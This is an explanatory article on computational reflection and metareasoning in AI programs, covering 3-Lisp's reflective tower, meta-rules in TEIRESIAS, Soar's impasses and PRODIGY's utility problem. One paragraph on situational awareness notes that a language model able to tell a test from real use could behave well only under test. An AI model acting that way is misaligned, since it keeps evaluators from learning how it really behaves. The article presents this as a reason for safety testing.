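# Computational reflection and rational metareasoning: how AI programs were built to represent and reason about themselves

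## What it takes for a program to represent itself

Computational reflection is when a computer program reasons about itself and changes its behaviour as a result. Most programs deal only with something outside them, such as a payroll or a patient's blood tests. A reflective program also holds data about its own workings, such as which rule it is about to apply or how long it has been running, and uses those data to decide what to do next. AI researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. In a related line of work, rational metareasoning, a program chooses which computations to run by weighing the likely benefit of each against the time and other resources it would use.

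The motive for building programs that represent themselves was practical. Expert systems, which applied stored rules to jobs like medical diagnosis, were designed as if they had unlimited time and memory, perfect knowledge, and no outside constraints. These assumptions rarely held, and Pattie Maes argued in *Computational reflection* (1988) that such programs fail as soon as any one of them is false. She thought learning would not solve the problem, because the knowledge a program collects for itself is also imperfect. In her view, the only remedy was for the program to reason explicitly about its limits.

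A program probably does not always need a model of itself to respond to its limits. A designer who foresees a limit can build in a response, as with a laptop that dims its screen when the battery runs low. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a workshop on the subject in 2004. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri acknowledged that adaptive and robust behaviour does not necessarily require an explicit model of oneself. Many researchers nevertheless expected that going much beyond the systems of the day would require one.

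### Object level and meta level

Here is a small program that looks for a number that divides *n*:

```
d = 2
tries = 0
repeat:
    if d divides n: answer d and stop
    d = d + 1
    tries = tries + 1
    if tries > 10000: switch to another method
```

Most of this program is about arithmetic. The variable *d* represents a possible divisor, while *tries* represents how much work the program has done. The last line uses *tries* to change how the program searches. The object level of a program is the part that works on the outside problem, here everything that concerns *n* and *d*. The meta level is the part that works on the object level, here the counter and the last line. Amir and colleagues note that psychologists make the same distinction in people. Memorising vocabulary is object-level thinking, while judging that one has learned the list, and stopping, is meta-level.

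Whether a program has a meta level is not always clear-cut. It depends on what the program's structures stand for in use, and an observer has some latitude in saying what that is. In this program, *d* equals *tries* plus 2 whenever the last line runs, so a programmer could delete the counter and write "if d > 10002" instead without changing the program's behaviour. The variable *d* would then stand for a candidate divisor in one place and for work done in another. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) warned in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that a theorist with a little imagination can find implicit reflection nearly everywhere.

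### Causal connection

Maes's definition requires more than a structure that somebody could read as being about the program. She first describes a computational system as one that holds internal structures representing some domain, and that answers questions about the domain or acts in it. The system is causally connected to the domain if a change in either the structures or the domain causes a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm and holds structures representing the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the structures change to match, and if the program changes the structures, the arm moves to the new position.

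Just as a program can represent an arm, a reflective system holds structures that represent aspects of itself and are causally connected to them. Together, these structures form its self-representation, and computational reflection is the system's reasoning about itself using that self-representation. Because of the causal connection, the self-representation is always accurate about whatever it covers, and the system's behaviour always complies with it. The program can therefore modify itself merely by reasoning. In the programming languages Maes surveyed, the interpreter, which is the underlying program that carries out the instructions of other programs, maintains this connection.

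Much that looks like self-representation fails this test. For example, the programmer could add a true comment to the divisor program, "this is slow when n is a large prime". The machine skips comments when it runs the code, so editing the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Changing the program doesn't update the comment either, so if the programmer speeds the program up, the comment becomes false.

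A log is connected to a program's behaviour in only one direction. If a program writes a line to a file after every attempt, recording the method it used and the time it took, a change in its behaviour will change the record. But only people read the file, so falsifying every line would not affect what the program does next.

In another version, the program opens the file after every thousand attempts, calculates how fast the current method is working, and switches methods if it has slowed down. Information about the running program goes into the record, and the record in turn changes how the program runs. Smith required the same two-way connection in people. In his example, a canoeist capsizes and concludes that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. He can't reach that conclusion without remembering what he was doing just before he capsized, and it is useless unless it changes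 how he paddles afterward.

Strictly speaking, even the program that reads its log does not fully meet Maes's definition, as the robot arm does. To meet it, changing the log's entry for "method in use" would have to change the method itself. A false entry may well affect what the program does next, but that effect will not make the entry true. The program is closer to what Amir and colleagues call self-monitoring, in which a system checks its own processing and intervenes in it without any need for general reasoning about itself.

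Maes's example of a reflective rule only prints the rule that has the highest priority in a situation and the data that match that rule. It counts as reflective because it reads the live state of the object level, in a form that the program could also alter. The printout itself is no more a self-representation than the log was. A programmer can add the reflective rule and later remove it without changing the interpreter or rewriting all the other rules.

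No self-representation is complete. Maes gives two reasons: a representation never contains everything about the thing it represents, and every system has a kernel that must stay closed to modification for the system to run. Smith adds that when a program steps back to reflect, it examines only a description of its state a moment earlier.

Researchers have not all used the word "reflection" in the same way. By 1986, according to Maes, Smith was calling all of this "introspection". He kept "reflection" for systems that represent themselves in relation to the world around them, for example by representing whether their own data describe that world accurately. Maes remarked that nobody had yet built such a system.

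### Why the self-description has to be explicit

Smith's 1982 work introduced 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp whose programs can inspect and alter their own running state. He first set out the assumption behind the work, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis and said most AI researchers accepted. It holds that any mechanical process that reasons intelligently contains structures that outsiders can read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures help to cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge. Under this hypothesis, a machine that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded contains a structure that stands for that fact and leads the machine to sensible answers about where dinosaurs could have lived.

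If the hypothesis is right that knowing is representational, a program that knows about itself must contain a representation of that knowledge. Smith concluded that the builder must formulate an explicit theory of how the program represents things and reasons, and encode that theory in the program, where it helps determine what the program does. The theory must be explicit because computers lack the rich, unspoken sense that people have of what a computer is doing. Although a program already consists of representations, Smith saw no more reason to expect it to have access to them than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter.

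The argument depends on a hypothesis that Smith did not assert. He saw no reason to believe that knowing is necessarily representational, and he doubted even that one could build a knower out of representations, but he adopted the hypothesis because he thought it deserved attention. The argument also assumes that a person wrote the theory down and put it in the machine. The hypothesis requires only that the theory be there, though the added assumption was safe for the programs Smith had in mind.

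An explicit theory also determines which questions about itself a program can answer. Smith called self-knowledge theory-relative for this reason. The divisor program's log records method and time, so the program can compare methods by speed. The log does not record memory use, so the program cannot react when memory runs out.

### Situational awareness and two sources of self-knowledge

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. Before the term was applied to language models, classical cognitive science used it for a loop of perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending them and projecting what comes next, according to *AI Awareness* (2025). Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, divide the current notion into self-knowledge,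 inferences about one's situation, and actions consistent with both. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, use a stricter definition, under which a model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and hold all this as self-locating knowledge. They illustrate self-locating knowledge with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He may learn that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) broadens the notion further to five levels, from a system identifying itself as an AI to predicting its own behaviour. Safety testers care about situational awareness because a model that can tell a test from real use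 could behave well only in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experimental evidence of models that can tell the two apart.

A self-representation is engineered if a designer specified its contents and use. The battery reading in a robot's memory and the counter in the divisor program are examples. A larger one comes from KRAKEN, a program that the company Cycorp built to question people and store their answers in a knowledge base. Amir and colleagues report that early versions did not represent their own goals, so KRAKEN could not work out whether a question served those goals, and that it could not recognise that its questions might be annoying the user. Cycorp then had the program keep a formal record of the entire interaction, including what the user typed, how the program interpreted it and what it displayed in return. The program could reason with this record.

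Learned self-knowledge is true information about itself that a model acquired in training, without anyone writing it in as a separate structure. The usual example is a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Berglund and colleagues describe two stages of training that could contribute. In the first, the model can learn how such systems work from papers, textbooks and code about language models. Later, when developers train it on human feedback, they reward it for accurate statements about itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, also counts knowing the limits of one's knowledge as part of self-awareness, which it treats separately from situational awareness. A model that correctly names its developer may only be reproducing a sentence from its training text, without connecting it to itself,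 just as the amnesiac does not connect the newspaper story to himself. Uuk and colleagues found that the positive studies they assessed did not separate self-knowledge from such memorisation, and experimenters have to design tests that distinguish the two.

### A courier robot and the order of the jobs

The example here is a hypothetical robot courier that carries parcels across a town, and its numbers are also invented. Boddy and Dean (1989) used a similar example, asking readers to imagine designing the control program of a robot courier for a delivery service in Manhattan.

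At 14:30, the courier is carrying a parcel due at a pharmacy at 15:00, and its battery gauge reads 30 per cent. One of the if-then rules in its rule base sends it to a charging point when the charge is below 35 per cent, and another sends it straight to the address when a delivery is due within 40 minutes. Its route planner finds a usable route within a second and tends to find shorter ones the longer it runs, but the courier stands still while the planner works.

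The courier already represents something about itself, since its program stores the battery's charge. This self-representation has no meta level, because the charging rule concerns the robot's body, not its reasoning. The link also runs only one way. When the battery drains, the stored figure falls, but writing 100 into memory doesn't charge the battery, because the courier has no equivalent of the motor that made the stored figure true for Maes's arm. Changing the rule base does change what the courier does. If a builder deletes the charging rule from the list that the program runs from, the courier no longer turns off to recharge. A two-way link is much easier to build between a program and its own rules than between a program and its battery.

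At 14:30 both rules apply, and they send the courier in different directions. Neither rule refers to the other, so the builder must first let the program read its own running state and treat the fact that both rules match as data. A further rule needs this data to choose between them, for instance by preferring the delivery when there is a charging point near the address. That choice depends on the courier's beliefs about charging points. To examine or doubt those beliefs, the program needs a way to state them as beliefs, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed several. Once the beliefs are in a definite form, the program can establish that something is missing from them, such as whether the bridge on the way to the pharmacy is open. Without a definite stock of beliefs, it could not distinguish lacking a piece of information from not having finished searching for it.

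Once the courier finds a gap, it can keep computing or set off and look at the bridge, but every minute of computing uses up part of its remaining half hour. To decide sensibly when to stop thinking, it must be able to identify what is still unsettled. It must also predict its own performance by estimating how much another ten seconds of planning would shorten the route. The stopping rule depends on this forecast and also determines what the forecast should be about. The last ability, rewriting itself, also requires a prediction of performance, this time for a program that has never run. Before the courier replaces its route planner or permanently deletes a rule, it needs some reason to expect the new version to do better than the old one. It can try the change and measure the result, or look beforehand for a proof that the change is an improvement.

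## Giving a program access to its own running state

In an ordinary rule-based program, the interpreter works out which rules match, while the rules refer only to batteries, deliveries and streets. Before the courier can deal with the clash between its two rules, a builder has to turn part of the running computation into data the program can inspect. Computer scientists call this reification. Smith's 3-Lisp provides reification for a whole programming language.

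### Expression, environment and continuation

Suppose a program must print twice the value of x + 1, and x is 4. While the interpreter works on x + 1, it keeps track of three things. The expression is the program text it is working on, x + 1. The environment is the list of variables and their current values, here x = 4. The continuation is the work that remains once x + 1 has a value, here doubling that value and printing the result.

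The main procedure of the 3-Lisp interpreter takes these three as its inputs. Smith named it NORMALISE, because it reduces an expression to its simplest form, such as 2 + 2 to 4. In outline it works like this:

```
normalise(exp, env, cont):
    if exp is already in simplest form: pass exp to cont
    if exp is a variable: look it up in env and pass its value to cont
    if exp is a procedure call: find the procedure, normalise its arguments,
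                                run it and pass the result to cont
```

A programmer can write this interpreter in the same language it interprets, which makes it a meta-circular interpreter. Lisp suits this because Lisp programs are data that other Lisp programs can take apart. Running a program through the meta-circular interpreter gives the same results as running it directly, but more slowly.

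### Why a self-interpreter is not yet reflective

The language now contains a description of how it runs programs, but the machine still runs them with its own built-in interpreter. If a program sets x to 4 and then calls the meta-circular interpreter to look up x, the lookup fails, because the built-in interpreter holds the value and the meta-circular one has a separate environment. Likewise, a "quit" command inside the interpreted program doesn't shut down the interpreter that is simulating it. As Smith points out, any general-purpose machine can model any other, itself included, without the model affecting the machine that runs it.

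Smith therefore set three requirements. At any point, the program must be able to get a full description of the state of its computation, and to inspect and modify that description. The program must be able to resume the computation from the description, including any modifications. And the inspecting code must itself be open to inspection, to any depth. He held that a programmer cannot add these abilities from within a finished language, because they depend on a causal connection to the basic workings of the machine, so the language designer has to build them in.

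### One reflective procedure, step by step

3-Lisp meets the requirements with reflective procedures. A reflective procedure receives its arguments as unprocessed expressions, rather than as values like an ordinary procedure, together with the environment and continuation in force at the call. It then runs as though its body were extra lines in the interpreter. A single line of the 3-Lisp interpreter makes this possible by checking whether a procedure is reflective and, if it is, handing control to it.

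Here is a reflective procedure in simplified notation:

```
reflective procedure supply-four(exp, env, cont):
    if x has no value in env:
        env = env with x set to 4
    normalise(exp, env, cont)
```

Suppose a user types `supply-four(x + 1)` when x has no value. If `supply-four` were an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would try to compute x + 1 first and stop with an error. Because `supply-four` is reflective, the interpreter instead passes it the unevaluated expression x + 1, an environment without x, and a continuation that prints the answer and waits for the next command.

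`supply-four` finds no x, makes an environment in which x is 4, and calls `normalise` with the original expression, the new environment and the original continuation. The interpreter looks up x, adds 1, and passes 5 to the continuation, which prints it. If the user had typed `2 * supply-four(x + 1)`, the continuation would have included the doubling, and the answer would have been 10.

A reflective procedure need not process its argument. Smith's procedure THREE ignores its argument and passes 3 to the continuation, so 2 + THREE() gives 5. If the argument is a command to print HELLO, the command never runs.

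Smith also used reflection for debugging, and one of his sessions shows that changing the state of a running computation doesn't redo work that depended on the old state. A program computes the sum and then the average of a list of numbers. The list is empty, so the averaging procedure calls a reflective debugger. The user replaces the list with -5, 0 and 20 and resumes the computation, which returns a sum of 0 and an average of 5. The average is right for the new list, but the program had already computed the sum from the old one.

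Smith thought Lisp needed an overhaul before it could support reflection cleanly. A reflective procedure handles pieces of program text, such as the numeral 4, while the program below it deals with the number four. Smith (1984) argued that Lisp's basic notion of evaluation does not properly distinguish the two, so he first designed a cleaned-up dialect, 2-Lisp, and built 3-Lisp on top of it. In *Reification without Evaluation*, Bawden (1988) disagreed that the overhaul was necessary and presented a simple interpreter that supported an infinite tower without it.

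### The tower of interpreters

Smith's third requirement leads to a regress. The user's program is level 0, and the interpreter that runs it is level 1. The body of `supply-four` runs at level 1. If that body calls another reflective procedure, the new procedure needs the environment and continuation of level 1, so it must run at level 2, in the interpreter that runs the level 1 interpreter. Because reflection is possible at every level, Smith defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. All of them run the same code, but each has its own state.

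No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all of them process only the interpreter's own standard code. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, calls such levels boring. With an ordinary program, level 1 processes the user's code and every level above it is boring. `supply-four` runs user-written code at level 1, so level 2 has to process that code, and only the levels from 3 up are boring.

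The simplest approach is to run the program directly on a conventional implementation until it calls a user-written reflective procedure. The implementation then restarts the computation from the beginning with one explicit copy of the interpreter between itself and the program, and adds another copy whenever it meets code that reflects one level higher. This works for any program that reflects to a finite depth, but each extra copy typically slows the program by orders of magnitude.

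Des Rivières and Smith (1984) cover a faster method called level-shifting. In a summary of that paper, des Rivières (1984) describes an implementation that shifts up a level when it reaches a user-written reflective procedure. It constructs the state that the interpreter one level up would have had if it had been running explicitly all along, and continues from there instead of starting again. When it later processes a call to `normalise`, it shifts back down and carries out the call directly. In the example, it shifts up when the user calls `supply-four` and down again when `supply-four` calls `normalise`.

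The implementation can reconstruct the state of an interpreter that never ran because of how Smith wrote the 3-Lisp interpreter. Its main procedures always call one another as their last step, so they leave no work pending at the level above. The continuation one level up is therefore the same each time the interpreter loops, unless a user's code interferes. The implementation saves this continuation in a list each time it shifts down and removes it when it shifts up.

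Shifting down is riskier, because user code at a higher level may have left something there that should take effect later. Des Rivières compares this to a time bomb, and doubts that every reflective language would allow a safe shift down. In 3-Lisp, the saved continuations record this unfinished work.

### Explaining the tower without reflection

Smith's account of the tower was hard to use as a definition. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) objected that existing explanations either used reflection to explain reflection or only described how an implementation works. They wanted a mathematical definition that a reader could follow without already understanding reflective languages.

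They had earlier modelled reification with a single interpreter and no tower. In that model, reification converts the interpreter's expression, environment and continuation into data, and reflection, in their narrower sense of the word, loads such data back into the interpreter. The model had no principled way to handle a reifying procedure that finishes without loading anything back. With a tower, the result goes to the interpreter above.

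To describe the tower, Wand and Friedman gave the interpreter a fourth input, the metacontinuation, which stands for the state of all the interpreters above the current one. It behaves like a stack of continuations. Reifying takes the top continuation off the stack and runs the procedure's body there, while reflecting puts the current continuation on the stack and starts a new interpreter below. The infinite tower then has a short definition:

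```
tower(n) = push(loop(n), tower(n + 1))
```

Here `loop(n)` is the continuation that reads a command at level n, runs it and prints the answer. The definition never ends, but the machine computes `tower(n + 1)` only when something reaches that level, so it computes only finitely many levels.

They built a language called Brown on this model. A user who types `exit` at the level 0 prompt arrives at a level 1 prompt, and typing it twice more leads to level 3. Brown programs can't access the metacontinuation as data, so the explanation relies on a part of the machine that they can't examine. This is probably a reasonable trade-off for the definition.

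### Procedural or declarative, read-only or modifiable

In 3-Lisp, a program's description of itself is also a program, the interpreter that runs it. Maes calls this procedural reflection. The description can't easily stop matching the system, because it is what runs the system. But the same code has to be both easy to reason about and fast to run, and these aims often conflict.

The alternative is declarative reflection, in which the self-representation consists of statements about the system, for instance that its reasoning must stay within a certain time. Such statements are much more convenient to reason with, but the interpreter has to find a way to make them true, and Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build this. 3-Lisp is at the procedural extreme. Smith acknowledged that a 3-Lisp program can set x to 3, or test whether x is 3, but cannot state that x is 3, so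 he called the language procedurally reflective and not fully reflective.

Builders also have to decide whether the program may change its running state or only read it. Read access is enough for tracing, explaining a decision, or noticing that two rules have matched. But a program with only read access can't repair anything, so `supply-four` could report that x has no value but couldn't supply one.

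Write access to its own running state lets a program fill in a missing value, but it also makes the program harder to maintain. Maes warns that a missing value may be the programmer's only sign of a mistake, and a program that fills it in without telling anyone removes that sign. Programmers also can't tell from the program's text alone what it will do, because the program or its interpreter may have changed by the time it runs. Hedonistic Learning's *Behavioral Reflection* goes further, claiming that this kind of power makes it impossible to understand any piece of code on its own.

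Even read access can constrain a language's designer if it exposes too much of the interpreter. Wand and Friedman note that 3-Lisp programs can detect essentially the whole text of the interpreter, so renaming one of its variables creates a different language, since some program could detect the change. They restricted this access in Brown.

### What the self-representation leaves out

Environments illustrate Smith's claim that self-knowledge is theory-relative. A non-reflective Lisp has no environment objects that a program can access. Environments are part of a theory people use to explain how Lisp behaves, and Smith built that theory into 3-Lisp so that its programs could access them. He could have chosen a different theory, since the lambda calculus, a mathematical model of computation, does not use environments.

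A description of an interpreter can add detail about one aspect while leaving out another. Maes compares three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter. The first treats the interpreter as a single block with an expression, environment and continuation. A program can use it to do something before or after each evaluation, but can't change how evaluation works. The second shows how the interpreter handles each type of expression, which lets a program change the rules for looking up variables, but it leaves out continuations. The third describes registers and memory addresses, which is useful for reasoning about running time and memory use, but it hides the recursive structure shown in the second.

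The theory in 3-Lisp leaves out error handling, input and output, the store of data structures as a whole, and garbage collection (recovering memory the program no longer needs).

The system must also have a fixed kernel, though its designer has some choice about what goes into it. Smith shows that users can define the usual "if" as a reflective procedure, but their definition relies on a more basic operation that picks one of two values depending on whether something is true. He argues, without a formal proof, that users can't build that operation from the other primitives. A designer could replace it with one that turns true and false into numbers, but would then have to supply that operation as a primitive.

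In *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, De Volder and Steyaert think the picture of a tower is misleading because it suggests that users can change the interpreter in any way they like. In the implementations they knew of, a user's additions affected the user's programs and the additions themselves, but never the core interpreter that ran both. They prefer to divide the interpreter openly into a fixed core and an adjustable part. In their example, the adjustable part is a table that lists new kinds of expression and the procedures for handling them.

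### How accurate the self-representation is

Maes's claim that a self-representation is always accurate holds in 3-Lisp for the environment and the continuation. When `supply-four` looks for x, it searches the same bindings that the interpreter would have used, so there is no second copy to go out of date. However, a level-shifting implementation has to construct part of this state on demand, and the result is accurate only if the implementer got that right. Maes says that the second interpreter, which makes the tower finite, has to be guaranteed to behave like the first.

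The claim is weaker for the interpreter's code. De Volder and Steyaert argue that if this code were the system's representation of itself, changing it would also change how the system runs the interpreter, but it doesn't. The code may well describe correctly how the language normally handles a user's program, but the two-way connection that Maes requires does not extend to the core.

In one of Maes's own examples, a knowledge base stores John's age along with data about that entry, such as where the value came from and a line of documentation. When somebody changes the age, the interpreter updates the record of its source. Nothing updates the documentation, so it can become false just as a programmer's comment can.

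A program can have an accurate representation of its own state and still be wrong about the world. If x stands for the number of parcels in a van, an environment with x = 4 correctly shows that the program is using 4, even if the van holds five. The claim of accuracy is best restricted to the state that the interpreter uses to run the program, such as variable values and pending work, at the time the program reads it.

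### Smith's later definition of reflection

By 1986, Smith was using "reflection" only for systems that represent themselves in relation to the world. According to Maes, the change came from the idea that thought and language depend on circumstances. Much of what a structure does for a system depends on who uses it, where and when, and the structure usually doesn't represent these circumstances.

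Suppose the courier robot has stored "charging point 200 metres ahead". Introspection, Smith's new name for what 3-Lisp does, would let the robot find this record and the rules that use it. But the record is true only for a robot at a certain place, facing a certain way. To send useful directions to another courier, the robot has to represent its own position and heading and convert the record into something like "charging point outside the station". A system that reflects in Smith's later sense can restate its thoughts in this way so that they no longer depend on "here", "now" and "self". 3-Lisp doesn't help a program do this, because its theory covers only the interpreter, not the machine's location.

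### What mainstream languages kept

Ordinary Lisps had no reflective tower, but they already had some reflective functions, such as one that tests whether a variable has a value. Maes gives an example in Zeta-Lisp of a program that uses such a facility while searching a network of linked items. A mistake in the network could make the program loop until it runs out of stack, the memory that holds its unfinished procedure calls. When that happens, a handler checks whether the network is circular. If it is, the handler stops the search and reports the error. Otherwise, it lets the search continue with a larger stack.

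Hedonistic Learning describes Smalltalk as probably the widely used language closest to full reflection. Research on reflection also inspired Common Lisp's Meta-Object Protocol. Ruby supports much less reflection, but a Ruby program can change its classes while it runs and decide how to handle calls to methods that don't exist.

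## Writing rules that choose among other rules

A rule system's interpreter repeatedly matches the rules against the current data, selects one of the rules that match, and applies it. At 14:30 the courier's charging rule and delivery rule both match, so the outcome depends on how the interpreter chooses between them.

In many early systems, the interpreter chose rules by a fixed method, such as taking the one with the highest priority number. Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, objected that such numbers record an order but not the reason for it. Suppose a programmer wants delivery rules to run before charging rules, and gives them priorities of 6 and 5. If someone later lowers the delivery rules to 4 for an unrelated reason, the order reverses, and nothing in the program shows that the programmer chose the original numbers to put delivery first.

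Builders could try to avoid the choice by making each rule's conditions so specific that few rules match at once. Davis thought this impractical, because the builder would have to compare every new rule with all the old ones. He expected large rule bases to reach saturation, where so many rules match that the program can't try them all.

### A rule about the program's own failure

EMYCIN was a general framework for building expert systems, made by removing the medical knowledge from the program MYCIN. Its rules could refer to what the program had failed to find out. In Maes's example, if the program does not know whether the patient has factors that interfere with bleeding, it concludes with certainty that there are none. This rule is self-referencing because its condition describes the program's knowledge rather than the patient.

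Such a rule is safe only if it runs last. Suppose another rule could find a bleeding factor from the patient's list of drugs. If the self-referencing rule runs first, the program rules out bleeding factors without checking the drugs.

In principle, EMYCIN runs its rules in an arbitrary order. Maes points out that the interpreter therefore contains an "obscure piece of code" that delays self-referencing rules until all the ordinary rules on the same question have run. A self-referencing rule doesn't show that it depends on this delay, and a builder who copied the rule into another system would get wrong answers. Even when the rules run in the right order, concluding that something is false because the system didn't find it needs a separate justification, which logics of ignorance are meant to provide.

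### Meta-rules in TEIRESIAS

TEIRESIAS, a program that Davis wrote to help experts build rule bases, moved part of the rule selection out of the interpreter and into meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan, gives four that worked with MYCIN. One prunes rules that mention an earlier organism that may be the same as the current one, marking them as definitely not useful if the culture did not come from a sterile source. Another orders rules for a pelvic abscess, putting those that mention Enterobacteriaceae (a family of bacteria) before those that mention gram-positive rods, with a certainty of 0.4.

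To find the value of some attribute A, such as the identity of an organism, the program does the following:

```
L = the rules that draw conclusions about A
M = the meta-rules attached to A
run M, collecting its conclusions about the rules in L
delete from L any rule that is definitely useless
sort L by the required orderings and by usefulness
run the rules in L
```

The program deletes a rule only when it is certain that the rule is useless. Davis also gives an example about choosing shares, in which a rise in the leading economic indicators makes it likely (0.7) that rules mentioning a coming recession are useless. The program moves those rules towards the end of the list but keeps them. MYCIN normally ran every rule on a question unless it reached an answer with certainty, so moving rules later saves work only if an earlier rule gives such an answer.

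Meta-rules concern whether a rule is worth trying, not whether it is correct. Davis illustrates this with a ten-year-old who has sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. The cause could be acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children, but a doctor would check for appendicitis first. If a builder added the condition "the patient is not a child" to the porphyria rule, the program could never diagnose porphyria in a child. A meta-rule can postpone the porphyria rule without disabling it.

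TEIRESIAS finds the rules that a meta-rule describes by reading their source code. It can also infer that a rule concerns a topic its text never mentions. For example, one rule about shares recommends the restaurant chain Wendy's to people investing in food service, without using the words "high risk". TEIRESIAS applies its ordinary investment rules to this rule. Food service employs many people on the minimum wage, so it is sensitive to inflation, and this sensitivity is some evidence of high risk. The program weighs this against other evidence, such as stable dividends, and classifies the rule as one about high-risk investments.

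TEIRESIAS examines the rules as they currently stand, so a builder can edit a rule without updating a list of the meta-rules that cover it. The meta-rules also affect how the program runs, because the interpreter runs the list they have sorted. This comes close to the two-way connection that Maes requires, at least for the order of the rules.

The meta-rules also help explain the program's behaviour. If a user asks why the program needs the trend in the economic indicators, TEIRESIAS can display the meta-rule about recessions.

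There is little evidence that meta-rules improved MYCIN's performance. Davis reports that he completed only about a dozen, and that MYCIN was still small enough to run all its ordinary rules. He admitted that the mechanism was something of "a solution looking for a problem". TEIRESIAS allowed further levels of meta-rules about meta-rules, but he found no examples. A meta-rule could act only on the current list of rules, so it couldn't express a strategy such as "try this method three times, then switch".

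### Tasks, impasses and intentions

Michael Genesereth's system MRS let builders state when a task starts and stops, what it outputs, whether it has taken place, and which task the program should do next. When several tasks were possible, the program used the statements about what to do next to choose between them. The courier's builder could write, for instance, that the courier should read its battery before planning a route if the last reading ended more than ten minutes ago. TEIRESIAS's meta-rules, by contrast, had no terms for when a task ran. MRS's small vocabulary could describe many methods of control, but the descriptions were not always easy to read.

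John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell designed Soar to reason about selection when the normal process gets stuck. Soar calls this an impasse, and Maes lists four types:

- **Tie:** several options are available, and nothing favours one of them.
- **Conflict:** the program's preferences contradict one another.
- **No change:** the program has no way to take the next step.
- **Rejection:** the program has ruled out every option.

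When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a subgoal to resolve it and works on that subgoal with its rules, as it would on any other problem. The courier's two matching rules would produce a tie. Within the subgoal, another rule could look for a charging point near the pharmacy and choose the delivery if there is one. When the battery is full, only the delivery rule matches, so Soar would spend no time choosing. TEIRESIAS, by contrast, looks for meta-rules whenever it starts on a goal. The disadvantage of waiting for an impasse is that a bad choice doesn't necessarily cause one, since Soar applies a wrong rule if it is the only one that matches.

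Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, went further and treated reasoning as a kind of action. People often pass on facts without saying what to infer from them, and drawing particular conclusions from bare facts is in general intractable. Doyle concluded that a program should sometimes decide whether to make an inference as carefully as it decides whether to take any other action. In his design, a single language describes the program's beliefs, desires, intentions, inferences and skills, and the program decides by weighing arguments for and against. He warned that these techniques seemed to need unusually large overhead in time, space and notation, but thought builders of intelligent machines had to accept it.

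The table shows how each system might describe the courier's situation.

| System | A description of itself that it could use | When it would use it |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | No rule has established whether the bridge is open | After trying the ordinary rules on the bridge |
| TEIRESIAS | Rules that mention deliveries should run before rules that mention charging | When it starts on a goal or draws a conclusion |
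| MRS | Route planning stopped at 14:31, and checking the bridge is the next task | When it chooses a task |
| Soar | Charging and delivering are tied | When it can't select an action |
| Doyle's design | Recharging is a desire, and delivering the parcel is an intention | When it deliberates about an inference or an action |

### The utility problem

Control rules take time to use, because the program has to check whether each one applies. Suppose checking a rule takes 5 steps, and the rule saves 40 steps when it applies. If it applies half the time, the expected gain per check is 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 steps. If it applies one time in ten, the expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1 step. The rule breaks even when it applies one time in eight, so a rule that saves steps whenever it applies can still slow the program down if it applies less often than that.

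Small losses add up as the rule base grows. If the program has ten such rules and exactly one applies at each decision, it takes 50 steps to check them and saves only 40. Researchers call this the utility problem. A single rule can also cause it. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes individual learned rules that take so long to match that they slow the whole system.

Steven Minton studied the problem in PRODIGY, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that control knowledge must save more time in total than the program spends testing whether it applies.

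As it searches, PRODIGY decides which point in the search to continue from, which goal to pursue there, which action to use, and which objects to use it on. For each decision, a control rule can select an option, reject it or prefer it to another. PRODIGY learns these rules by explanation-based learning, in which a program proves why an example turned out as it did and keeps only the facts used in the proof. Suppose a robot fails to carry a red box through a locked door because it has no key. The proof uses the lock and the missing key but not the colour, so the new rule rejects the same move for boxes of any colour.

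In a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf (1991) describes the experiments. Minton used three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. He generated problems at random, and the full analysis covered several hundred. In each domain, PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. Then, in a settling phase, it estimated each rule's utility, meaning the average search effort the rule saved minus the average effort of using it. Finally, Minton tested PRODIGY on problems of gradually increasing complexity.

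PRODIGY ran two to three times faster with the rules it had learned, close to the speed-up from rules that people had written by hand. To achieve this, it had to discard most of the rules it generated, typically keeping only about 20 per cent, and rewrite rules in forms that were faster to check. Without enough filtering, a system like PRODIGY could run slower after learning than before, because it matched all its control rules at every step. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, therefore warned that control knowledge learned in this way may not be useful in practice.

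Zito-Wolf found weaknesses in how PRODIGY estimated the utility of its rules. PRODIGY can credit ineffective rules with savings that a good rule produced, so it may misjudge both. For example, suppose five rules each take 5 steps to check, and all of them save the same 40 steps in the same half of cases. Any one of them alone would save an average of 15 steps after subtracting the steps needed to check it. If the program divides the average saving of 20 steps equally, it credits each rule with 4 steps, fewer than the 5 needed to check it. The program then discards all five, when it should have kept one.

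The results also depended on the training problems. Minton arranged them in order of increasing difficulty because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple problems. Zito-Wolf adds that good control rules should reduce the number of options at each decision, so the benefit should grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The data showed a consistent speed-up but did not clearly show this growth.

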